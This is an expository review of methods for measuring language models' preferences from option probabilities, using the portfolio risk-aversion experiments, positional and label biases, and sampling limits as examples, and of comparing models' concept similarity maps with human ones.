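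The rows seem to capture something about meaning. Golowich and colleagues matched each opening to the one with the closest row, and most of the sample pairs they displayed had related meanings. Relations between rows also usually held when the columns changed drastically. If a weighted sum of some openings' rows nearly cancelled out for ordinary continuations, it usually did so for continuations made of randomly shuffled tokens too. Tables from different models shared much of this structure.

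The researchers used these relations to continue a text indirectly. Using shuffled continuations, they fitted weights so that a weighted sum of the rows for nonsense openings approximated the target text's row. To write each new token, they gave the model every nonsense opening followed by the words written so far, took the weighted sum of the logits, and applied softmax. The continuations clearly reflected the target text, and were closer to the model's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint. So part of what distinguishes one text from another affects the model's predictions even when gibberish follows the text, and an experimenter can detect it without carefully chosen continuations.

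The axes of the map are still arbitrary when the table has low rank. We can write a table of rank d as dot products of d-dimensional vectors for its openings and columns, but applying any invertible matrix A to one set of vectors and A⁻ᵀ to the other gives the same table. Each point also represents a whole text, so two openings may be close because they share a subject, a style or a grammatical form. To map animals this way, we would need prompts that differ only in the animal, and we would have to decide which differences in the continuations should count.

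## Reading preferences directly from option probabilities

A forced-choice question avoids some of the trouble with unlikely tokens, because two or three answer letters hold nearly all the probability. Buchanan and Foster used such questions to measure how language models trade return against risk. They start from the fact that drawing a token by softmax is the same as adding independent Gumbel noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every logit and taking the token with the highest total. Sampling from a language model is therefore a random utility model. Analysts studying people have to assume a distribution for the noise and infer the utilities, but with an open-weight model they know that distribution and can read the fixed part of each utility, the logit, directly.

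The identity holds for any logits, including those of "all" and "the" after "So long and thanks for". We therefore need an experiment to test whether the logit of the letter A measures the value of portfolio A.

### Portfolio choices from twelve models

In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster gave portfolio questions to seven open-weight and five closed models, all answering with one letter and no prior reasoning. The portfolios had expected returns of 2% to 18% and standard deviations of 10% to 55%. For most tests, the researchers asked each question twice, swapping the portfolios between the letters, and calculated

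Δz = ½ (Δu − Δu′)

where Δu is the logit of A minus the logit of B, and Δu′ is the same gap after the swap. An advantage that the letter A has in both versions cancels out, leaving the part that depends on the portfolios.

They scored six conditions that a stable utility should meet, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Condition | Requirement | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The listed letters hold all the probability | 0.758 to 1.000 |
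| Reflexivity | Two copies of one portfolio are equally likely | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Higher return with lower risk wins | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | If a beats b and b beats c, a beats c | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Continuity | As a portfolio gradually improves from worse than another to better, the odds pass through even | 1.000 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both others leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

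The perfect scores on monotonicity, transitivity and continuity don't show that the model takes risk into account, because a model that ignored risk and always favoured the higher return would also pass these tests.

The failures are large. The reflexivity score is twice the probability of the less likely letter, so even the best score, 0.836, means a split of about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios. Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001, so one letter got 99.95% of the probability. The independence score is 2/(1 + r), where r is the factor by which the third portfolio changes the odds. Gemma 4's score of 0.122 means a fifteenfold change, and Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.920 means a change by a factor of about 1.2.

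To measure risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the utility

V = μ − βR, where R = μ² + σ²

A positive β means risk aversion. They fitted the corrected gaps with a regression on the differences in μ and R between the two portfolios:

Δz = θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR

The first slope gives κ, the number of logits per unit of utility, and the ratio of the slopes gives the risk aversion, β = −θ₂/θ₁. For closed models, the same two quantities were fitted to repeated answers by maximum likelihood.

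| Model | Reflexivity | Independence | κ | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 0.632 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 1.482 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 0.098 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 0.249 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 0.039 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 0.162 | 0.005 |
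| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | 0.393 | 0.004 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | 0.284 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | 0.381 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | 0.488 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | 1.044 | 0.004 |

Every model was risk averse, but to very different degrees. If a portfolio's standard deviation rose from 20% to 30%, its return would have to rise from 10% to 11.6% to compensate under Qwen 3 8B's preferences, and to 18.4% under Ministral 3's.

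Buchanan and Foster then tested the estimator on known preferences by training Llama 3.1 8B until its logit gaps matched the formula for a chosen β. With a target of 0.0001, the estimate on new questions was 0.000087, and with a target of 0.0045 it was 0.00456. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but based on their printed standard errors, 0.000003 and 0.000017, both lie outside. The misses are small in practice. The test shows that the estimator works when a model's choices follow the formula, but it doesn't show whether an ordinary model's choices do.

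Training on the gaps alone also lowered the independence score, one measure of how consistent the choices are, from 0.92 to 0.36 for the lower target and 0.59 for the higher one. The scores rose to 0.95 and 0.80 only when the researchers added training terms that directly penalised violations of independence.

### From a letter's logit to an option's utility

The estimator assumes that a letter's logit equals κ times the utility of its option, plus a shift that is the same for every token in that prompt. Subtracting one logit from another removes the shift, but κ has to be the same in every prompt. If κ were 1 in one prompt and 2 in another, the same difference in utility would produce twice the logit gap in the second. This is another form of Xing's problem of uneven attention, and it can put options in the wrong order when an analyst combines many comparisons.

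Buchanan and Foster's checks suggest that κ isn't constant. For the main estimates, they selected questions with large and varied differences in return and risk. When they drew questions at random instead, κ rose by 7% to 47% in all seven open-weight models, and the formula explained only 48–71% of the variation in the logit gaps, down from 89–98%. Perhaps logit gaps grow less than proportionally with utility gaps, so questions with large differences produce a lower κ. The estimates of β changed by at most 12%, because any factor that multiplies both slopes equally cancels in their ratio.

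Rewording the question affected β more. In the example above, Llama 3.1 8B would need a return of 16.0% to accept the extra risk under the original wording and 13.3% under a version with neutral synonyms. Under a terse version that listed the same numbers, it would need only 10.1%, so its measured risk aversion nearly disappeared. Gemma 4 was fairly stable, needing between 12.5% and 12.8% under all three wordings.

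### Position and label

A model may favour a place in the list (position bias) or a symbol such as A (label bias). *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, reviews a dispute over which matters more, and cites a preference for "A" across 43 models that persisted when the options were in random order. Swapping the contents of the options while keeping A first cancels both biases, so an experimenter doesn't need to settle the dispute.

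Position bias is stronger when the options are closer in value. In the open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested, position decided none of the 1,260 choices where one portfolio was better on both return and risk. It decided 14% of choices that traded return against risk, and 42% of those between portfolios designed to be about equally good. The 14% figure contradicts the claim in their paper's main text that the bias appears only between identical portfolios and so has no economic consequence.

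Other experiments also found little order bias when the models could identify a right answer, and sometimes severe bias when the options were harder to separate. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that reordering the answers to law school admission questions made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, which nearly always chose the right answer. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) removed the questions from a legal test and left only the four options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last one 45% of the time and the first 7.7% of the time. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models chose the better of two summaries, and swapping the order reversed the verdict for 24% of pairs with GPT-OSS-120b and 53% with DeepSeek-V3.1.

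Near-ties need more caution than strong preferences. A scale built from many pairs can stay nearly the same even when swapping the order of the options reverses some choices. In one comparison in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with language models, swapping the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs, but the scores from the two orders correlated at 0.982.

Swapping the order of the options works best when the analyst averages log-odds rather than probabilities. Suppose the first slot adds 4 to an option's log-odds, and the model's preference for X over Y adds 1 to X's. With X first, X has log-odds of 5 and a probability of 99.3%. With Y first, X has log-odds of −3 and a probability of 4.7%. The log-odds average to 1, which recovers the preference and corresponds to a probability of 73%. The probabilities average to 52%, which wrongly suggests that the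 model is nearly indifferent.

With more options, experimenters can rotate the list so that each option appears once in every position. PriDe, a method described in *SCOPE* (2025), needs less computation. It estimates a model's preference for each label from 5% of the questions and corrects for that preference in the rest. Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a better measurement. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rotating a list of scores with repeating it in one order. Rotation detectably improved agreement with human ratings only in the 8 of 12 tests where the models had the strongest bias, but it never reduced agreement.

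### One answer, several wordings

An answer's probability can be low because the model also expresses the same answer in other words. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of "computer" and "PC". If only "computer" is on the experimenter's list, any probability the model gives "PC" isn't counted. Their correction adjusts each option for how likely it is in that kind of task without the specific question, so a phrase doesn't score highest just because it is common.

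*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a simple test of whether probability on strings outside the list could change the top choice. It can't if the total is less than the gap between the top two options. Suppose "sofa" has 0.50, "chair" has 0.35, a third listed option has 0.05, and strings outside the list have the remaining 0.10. "Sofa" stays on top because 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.15. But the measured strength of the preference can still be inaccurate. The measured odds are 1.4 to 1, but they would be 1.1 to 1 if the missing 0.10 belonged to "chair" and 1.7 to 1 if it belonged to "sofa".

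Letters reduce this problem but don't remove it, because "A" with a space before it is usually a different token from "A" without one. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that switching between the two versions could change the top answer to more than half of the questions. Adding up the probabilities of all the versions fixes this, and Buchanan and Foster did so. Even then, they found about a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's probability on tokens that were not valid answers.

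### The first token and the written answer

Wang and colleagues measured how often a model's most likely first-token letter differed from the answer it went on to write. On questions from American opinion surveys, the two differed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained much of the mismatch, but not all. The mismatch grew when the prompt included an example question with "C" as its answer. The most likely first-token letter for Llama 2 70B was then C about 85% of the time, although its written answers were spread more evenly.

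One fix is to begin the model's reply for it, as Buchanan and Foster did with "I choose Option", so that a letter has to come next. This solves the format problem, but it may also produce a choice from a model that would otherwise have refused. In that case, the result shows what the model does when it cannot refuse.

Reading the model's written answer isn't clearly more stable than reading its first-token probabilities. Wang and colleagues found the written answer more consistent in five of six models when they shuffled the options, and *Look at the Text* supports that result. Shen and colleagues compared the two methods on 206 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Neither method was consistently more stable when they changed the style of the prompt. Using rotated options to correct for label preferences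 helped the first-token method. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correction cut the rate at which the top answer changed between prompt styles from 60% to 27%. The rate stayed above 20% for 10 of the 13 corrected models.

Their most stable method scored the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree", by the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Part of that stability may come from taking the geometric mean. Suppose the letters A and B have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and each answer has three more tokens that are certain given the letter. The geometric means are the fourth roots, 0.97 and 0.56, which become 63% and 37% when scaled to add up to one. This divides the log-odds by four, as a temperature of 4 would, so any disturbance also looks smaller. If the options differ in length, the method divides their log-probabilities by different numbers, so the gaps between them no longer have a common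 scale.

### What instruction tuning does to the grading

When a model has no reason to favour any answer, its probabilities should be nearly even. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) tested this by asking models for a random whole number and computing the probability of each one, adding the probabilities of its spellings with and without a leading space. In all 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model's probabilities were further from even. For numbers from 1 to 30, the base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 17 slightly less than an even share, but the tuned version gave it a probability of 0.9996. Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17 before tuning (0.178) and 15 afterwards (0.993).

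Gemma 3's answer of 17 doesn't show an intense preference for that number, and a probability near 1 for a charity or a policy might likewise reflect a habit of settling on one answer. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) traced this habit through the training of OLMo-2. They asked the model to answer with specified frequencies and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match those frequencies. The average was 24% for the base model and rose after each of three stages of post-training, to 32%, 41% and 44%.

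Jang and colleagues also told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls, and switched to B when they reversed the percentages. So its answers reflected which option should be more common, but not by how much. When asked to describe the frequencies instead, it gave them correctly. On opinion surveys, its descriptions of how the public would answer were about twice as close to the real results as the pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents. Such descriptions are useful for predicting a population's answers, but they don't measure how strongly the model itself favours an option.

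Some of the concentration reflects style, so an experimenter who reads preferences from the first token may be measuring the model's habits of phrasing instead. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the tuned Gemma 4 31B put 0.995 of its probability on one opening token when solving school mathematics problems. Forcing it to begin with a much less likely token barely changed its accuracy. In *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025), a few opening words from a small assistant model narrowed what a much larger base model wrote next.

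### When the model reasons before choosing

Reasoning models make the first token useless for this purpose. Ansari found that Qwen3-0.6B began its reply with a marker that opens a block of reasoning, with a probability of 0.99965, which left almost nothing for an answer. The quantity of interest is the probability of an answer over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it, which *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) writes as a sum. For prompt x, answer a and reasoning z,

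P(a | x) = Σ P(z | x) P(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z.

When a model reasons before answering, the letter's probability at the end of one line of reasoning shows only how likely that letter is given that reasoning, and by then the choice is usually settled. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, had models reason and answer repeatedly with their earlier answers in view. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. Suppose 70% of a model's lines of reasoning end in A and 30% in B, each with a final probability of 0.999. A single reading would suggest near-certainty, although the model is divided. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) proposes tracking the answer's probability during the reasoning, which can show when the choice becomes settled.

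Reasoning does not remove position bias either. When Buchanan and Foster asked four models to explain themselves before choosing, the estimated advantage of the first slot grew from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2. In Qwen 3 8B, the bias went from 0.30 logits in favour of the first slot to 1.14 against it. Risk aversion fell in two of the models and rose in the other two.

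### When the provider hides the probabilities

If a provider doesn't reveal option probabilities, the experimenter has to estimate them by sampling answers repeatedly and counting how often each option appears. For an option with probability p, the estimate from n independent draws has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n].

| Draws | Standard error near 50% | Chance of never seeing a 1% option |
|---|---|---|
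| 5 | 22 points | 95% |
| 20 | 11 points | 82% |
| 100 | 5 points | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.004% |

Sampling at a lower temperature is more likely to miss an improbable option. At a temperature of 1, five draws have a 59% chance of missing an option whose probability is 10%. Shen and colleagues calculate that this chance rises to 81% at a temperature of 0.7, which, with two options, shrinks the 10% to about 4%. Some services also discard unlikely tokens before drawing, so those tokens never appear, however many draws are taken. Ansari found that one common setting left Qwen3-0.6B with only 5 of 30 possible numbers at a temperature of 0.7.

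Sampling is least precise for strong preferences. If all 20 answers are A, the probability of A could plausibly be anything above 86%, so the logit gap could be 2 or 20. Jang and colleagues measured gaps between GPT-4o's top two tokens that ranged from 3.75 to more than 16. The second token has a probability of about 2% at a gap of 3.75 and about one in nine million at 16, but in both cases 20 draws would usually all give the top token. They could measure these gaps because OpenAI's service returned the probabilities of GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens. Buchanan and Foster state that OpenAI doesn't reveal such probabilities, and they sampled the same model instead.

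Sampling can also bias a score. A model that chose evenly between two identical portfolios would get an average reflexivity score of about 0.82 from 20 draws, because the draws rarely split 10 to 10. The near-zero scores for the GPT and Claude models are too low for sampling noise to explain, but it probably accounts for some of their shortfall on independence.

The swap correction is also less reliable with so few draws. In the earlier example, where the first slot was worth 4 and the real preference 1, there is about a one in three chance that all 20 draws in both orders will pick the first slot, in which case the counts would show no preference. Buchanan and Foster handled this by fitting all the questions together, with one term for the average advantage of the letter A. They asked 400 questions in both orders with 20 draws per order, or 16,000 answers per model, so β could be fairly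 precise even though each question's probability wasn't. But a single term corrects only for the average bias, and the bias varies. In Qwen 3 8B, it favoured the first slot on the selected questions and the second slot on the random ones.

An experimenter can replace some repeated questions with questions that vary the options. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) fits a utility model to answers at a temperature of zero, where repeating a question adds almost nothing. Its noise term represents unexplained differences between questions, not randomness in the answers. An experimenter could also raise the return of a risky portfolio in steps and note where the model switches to it. This locates the point of indifference without using probabilities. Position bias is strongest near that point, so the experimenter should run the series with the options in both orders and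 expect two switching points, with the underlying point of indifference somewhere between them.

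## Concept maps from models compared with human ones

Researchers give people and models the same similarity task and see how closely the resulting concept maps match. The human map gives them at least something to compare the model's map with. A model's measured preferences are hard to check because nobody knows what its real preferences are, or whether it has any.

### Colours, tones and tastes described in words

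Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of sensations described in text. The prompts gave colours, for example, as web colour codes, such as #FF0000 for red. Each model rated every pair ten times, and the researchers correlated the average ratings with human data.

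| Sense | Items | Human data | Model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | New ratings | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | Published confusions | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | Published ratings | GPT-4 | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 16 recordings | New ratings | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | Published confusions | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 instruments | Published ratings | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

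The researchers converted the confusions into similarities with the formula from the similarity-choice model.

Multidimensional scaling of GPT-4's ratings arranged 23 colours in a colour wheel. The pitch ratings fell as two tones moved further apart but jumped at 12 semitones, or one octave. Western listeners likewise hear notes an octave apart as especially alike. In three dimensions, GPT-3's ratings formed a spiral with one turn per octave. But the researchers had first averaged the ratings of all pairs separated by the same interval, which makes a regular curve almost inevitable. The jump at the octave is therefore better evidence of a human-like pattern than the spiral's regular shape.

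The loudness result is less impressive than it looks. The eight tones differed only in level, from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels, so if a prompt states the levels, a model can come close to the human ratings by subtracting one number from the other. Every prompt also included three real human ratings to show the format, equivalent to about a tenth of the 28 pairs of loudness levels, compared with 1% of the 300 pairs of tones in the pitch study.

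### What counts as a human level of agreement

Marjieh and colleagues also measured how well two halves of their human raters agreed on pitch and consonants. The correlation was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, and they concluded that GPT-4 was on a par with people.

This standard is a little too easy, because half the raters give a noisier average than all of them. Suppose the two halves correlate at 0.46 for consonants, and the researchers compared GPT-4 with the full average. A standard formula then puts the reliability of that average, meaning its expected correlation with the average of another group of the same size, at 2 × 0.46 / 1.46 = 0.63. A perfect predictor of what the raters have in common would correlate with the average at √0.63, or about 0.79, which is the ceiling for consonants. The ceiling for pitch is 0.97. GPT-4 was close to the ceiling for pitch and well below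 it for consonants.

In *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2024) applied representational similarity analysis to ratings of how related 67 common words are in meaning. Eight people had rated all 2,211 pairs. The researchers ran each model 24 times, usually under an invented name such as "Ms. Olson", and correlated the model's average ratings with the human average. The correlation was 0.740 for GPT-4o with the names and 0.758 without them. Correlations between pairs of the eight people ranged from 0.363 to 0.654, with a median of 0.504.

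GPT-4o's score is higher than any of these, but it comes from comparing two averages, while the human figures come from comparing individuals. If the eight people share one underlying structure, with equal noise in each person's data, another person would correlate at about 0.67 with their average, and a perfect predictor at about 0.94. By that estimate, GPT-4o predicted the group's average better than a typical person would, but fell well short of a perfect predictor.

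The 24 runs of GPT-4o also resembled each other far more than the eight people did. Giving the model different names did not make its answers vary nearly as much as people's, so the runs were effectively repeated answers from one respondent. Raising the temperature made answers vary more but had almost no effect on how closely the model matched people. For GPT-4, the correlation with people was 0.687 at a temperature of 0.01 and 0.699 at 1.5.

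### Whether the map survives a change of task

If a map describes how a respondent organises concepts, a different similarity task should produce much the same map. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, tested this with 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians. They used three kinds of human data:

- Dutch-speaking students in Belgium had listed features of each item, and four raters had checked which features applied to which items.
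- Eighteen American workers made 3,600 triplet judgments, choosing which of two words was closer in meaning to a third.
- Ten American workers rated all 435 pairs on a seven-point scale.

The researchers made three-dimensional maps from the features and triplets. They then compared the structures from all three tasks in pairs, using squared Procrustes correlation, which is the share of variation in one structure that the other accounts for. The human scores were 0.96 for features and triplets, 0.84 for features and ratings, and 0.72 for triplets and ratings, despite the differences in language and country.

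GPT-3 then did the same tasks. Its structures matched the human ones as follows:

| GPT-3's task | Human features | Human triplets | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Triplets | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Ratings | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.51 |

GPT-3's ratings also accounted for less than half of the variation in its own feature and triplet maps. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, did even worse, and its ratings failed to separate tools from reptiles. Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a stable core of concepts they use in every task, while a language model computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text and may have no such core.

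GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale, which would explain the table about as well. In that case, its ratings reveal little about its concepts. Its features and triplets both produced fairly human maps, and each map accounted for 72% of the variation in the other, which equals the lowest human score. Only the ratings were far off. The human scores may also overstate how well the human maps agree, since maps can agree closely just by separating tools from reptiles, and the human maps showed comparatively little structure within each group.

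Ogg and colleagues partly update this comparison with a newer model, GPT-4o. For 55 objects, people's ratings of the words correlated at 0.729 with a human map based on pictures of the objects. GPT-4o's word ratings correlated with its picture ratings at only 0.478 or 0.527, depending on the set of pictures. Its word ratings correlated with the human picture map at 0.686, higher than the 0.606 its picture ratings reached on the better set. When GPT-4o described each picture and then rated its own descriptions, the correlation with the human map rose to 0.653. This suggests that at least some of the inconsistency came from how the model handled images.

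### Odd-one-out choices by the million

The largest comparison uses the 1,854 objects that SPoSE mapped. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, provides 4.7 million human choices about photographs of these objects. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave the same triplets to two models. ChatGPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. SPoSE then produced a map with 66 dimensions for each model, to match the human map.

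| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices that the respondent's own map predicts | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Estimated ceiling | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects that the map places in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions per object needed to explain nearly all choices | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

The first two rows measure how orderly each respondent's choices are, not agreement between respondents. The ceilings are also odd. Du and colleagues estimated them by repeating 1,000 questions at a temperature of 0.01, where a model should give nearly the same answer every time. ChatGPT-3.5's ceiling of 65.1% suggests that something besides sampling noise changed its answers.

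The researchers found that 31 of ChatGPT-3.5's 66 dimensions, and 42 of Gemini's, each correlated above 0.4 with at least one human dimension. All three maps had dimensions for animals, food and vehicles. The researchers also counted 38 dimensions as common to all three maps, but they accepted any correlation above 0.2, so matched dimensions could share as little as 4% of their variation.

The human map had dimensions for red, white and black that the models' maps lacked. This is unsurprising for ChatGPT-3.5, which was given no images of the objects, but Gemini was given images. The models' maps also split some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and headwear. These differences affected individual choices. In one example, people grouped objects by the colour red, while ChatGPT-3.5 grouped them by whether they were protective.

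Du and colleagues also compared the maps with brain scans of people looking at photographs of natural scenes. They estimated where each scene would fall on the 66 dimensions, then checked how well the similarities between scenes matched the similarities between the patterns of brain activity they evoked. ChatGPT-3.5's map did about 60% as well as the human map, and Gemini's about 85% as well. When they instead fitted weights to predict the activity at each point in the brain, the figures rose to 90% and nearly 100%. The second test is more lenient because the weights can compensate for a map that gives its dimensions the wrong relative importance.

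A smaller test suggests that a later model still has difficulty with pictures. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o and people picked the odd one out among images of materials. They made the same choice 47% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's choices fitted a map better than people's did, so a good fit is not evidence that a model's map resembles the human one.

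### Comparing maps one axis at a time

A single score for a whole map can't show which features two respondents both use. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) therefore compared the axes separately in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*. They used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological types, and had models rate the similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9.

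GPT-4o's rating was a weighted average of its 20 most likely responses, calculated from their log-probabilities. For example, if 4 and 5 each had a 50% probability, the rating would be 4.5. The other models gave a single whole number.

The researchers used nonmetric scaling to produce an eight-dimensional map for each model. They then fitted each map to an existing human map using Procrustes alignment, which here could also stretch each axis separately. The table shows the correlation along each axis for two models that handle images and text, and for ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier.

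| Axis | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Strength of colour | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's ratings contain information about hue that its eight-dimensional map mostly leaves out. GPT-4o appears to make little use of hue in that map, but with ten dimensions the correlation for hue rose to 0.80. The extra flexibility can't explain the increase, because rotating two unrelated maps of 360 rocks would typically give a correlation below 0.2.

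Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict how people classify rocks. In an earlier experiment, people had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten types. The researchers predicted their answers with a standard model of categorisation:

P(type J for rock i) ∝ [ Σ exp(−c dᵢⱼ) ]^γ

The sum runs over the examples of type J that people had studied, and dᵢⱼ is the distance on the map between rock i and example j. The researchers fitted c, γ and a guessing rate. The map from human ratings explained 83.5% of the variation in people's answers, while GPT-4o's explained 89.5% and Llama 4 Scout's 86.0%.

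A model's map can predict people better than their own map. Most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, and Sanders and colleagues think the models' ratings measured the same structure with less noise. The advantage shrank to 92.8% versus 92.1% when they added five features that people had rated and let the importance of every dimension vary.

Qwen's map had the highest average correlation with the human axes, slightly above GPT-4o's, but explained only 75.7% of the variation in the first test. With adjustable weights and the extra features, it explained 89.4%. Qwen's map may contain the right axes in the wrong proportions, which the stretching in the Procrustes step would have hidden.

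### Which models come closest

Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared 77 open models. They chose 128 of the 1,854 objects and asked each model 35,000 questions about which of two objects was most similar to a third. They then used the crowd kernel to turn each model's answers into a 30-dimensional map. A rule of thumb for the number of judgments needed, items × dimensions × log₂(items), gives 128 × 30 × 7, or about 26,900. Finally, they aligned each model's map to the human map with Procrustes alignment and measured how much of the variation in the human map it explained.

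The best score was 0.492, for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the worst was 0.025, for GPT-J-6B. Instruction tuning predicted the score better than any other property the researchers considered. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.104 as a base model and 0.459 after instruction tuning, and Gemma 3 27B went from 0.143 to 0.460. Size mattered much less among the tuned models. Gemma 3 4B scored 0.438, almost as high as the 27B version. Across all 77 models, larger ones tended to score higher, but size did not help explain the scores further once the analysis included tuning and architectural features such as the length of the model's internal vectors.

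Instruction tuning may make a model's concepts more human, or it may make the model better at answering the question. The base models saw the question followed by "Answer:", and any that continued the text some other way would have produced a noisy map, whatever their concepts were like. The correlation of 0.68 between scores on an instruction-following test and the match to people favours the second explanation, as does the fact that some base models did well, including Falcon3-10B at 0.406. Comparing the probabilities of the two object names directly would help to settle the question, since the model wouldn't have to write a usable answer.

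More capable models don't necessarily have concept maps closer to people's. Several open models scored higher than GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 did far better on a standard test of reasoning. FastText, a much simpler system that stores one fixed vector per word, also scored surprisingly high.

Some of the remaining mismatch comes from the set-up. People saw photographs, but the models received only names, and words with several meanings matched less well. For example, "bow" meant a knot with two loops in the experiment, but a model could read it as a weapon.

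### Features missing from the models' maps

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked which features of a concept a model can learn from text. They compared human ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The models' ratings were close to human ratings on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less close on sensory features, and least close on features involving bodily action. Models also trained on images matched human ratings better on visual features and on some related ones, such as how things feel to the touch.

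This is consistent with the colour wheel result. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models codes that specify each colour exactly, and much has been written about how colours relate. But few people write down how a hammer feels in the hand, since their readers already know. The weaker correlations for taste and timbre fit this account.

Another gap concerns typicality, or how good an example of its category something is. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, collected ratings from three psychological studies of the 1970s, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. In these ratings, a dress is a better example of clothing than a plaster is. The researchers used the internal vectors of more than 40 models to sort the items into groups. At their best layer, the models averaged about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. But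 for most models, typicality scores computed from the vectors had a correlation below 0.2 with people's ratings.

Ogg and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Most of their models agreed with people better on pairs within a category than on pairs from different categories. GPT-4o's correlation with people was 0.781 within categories and 0.598 between them. It rated nearly all pairs from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone", close to zero, while people still distinguished among them.

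The two studies measured different things. The typicality scores came from the vectors that a network stores for words before it processes any context, and these vectors may not predict the model's answers well. Du and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's choices correlated with human similarities at 0.70 and its internal vectors at 0.42, though the gap was much smaller for Llama 3.1, at 0.51 and 0.49. A model whose stored vectors only weakly reflect typicality might therefore still answer correctly that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin.

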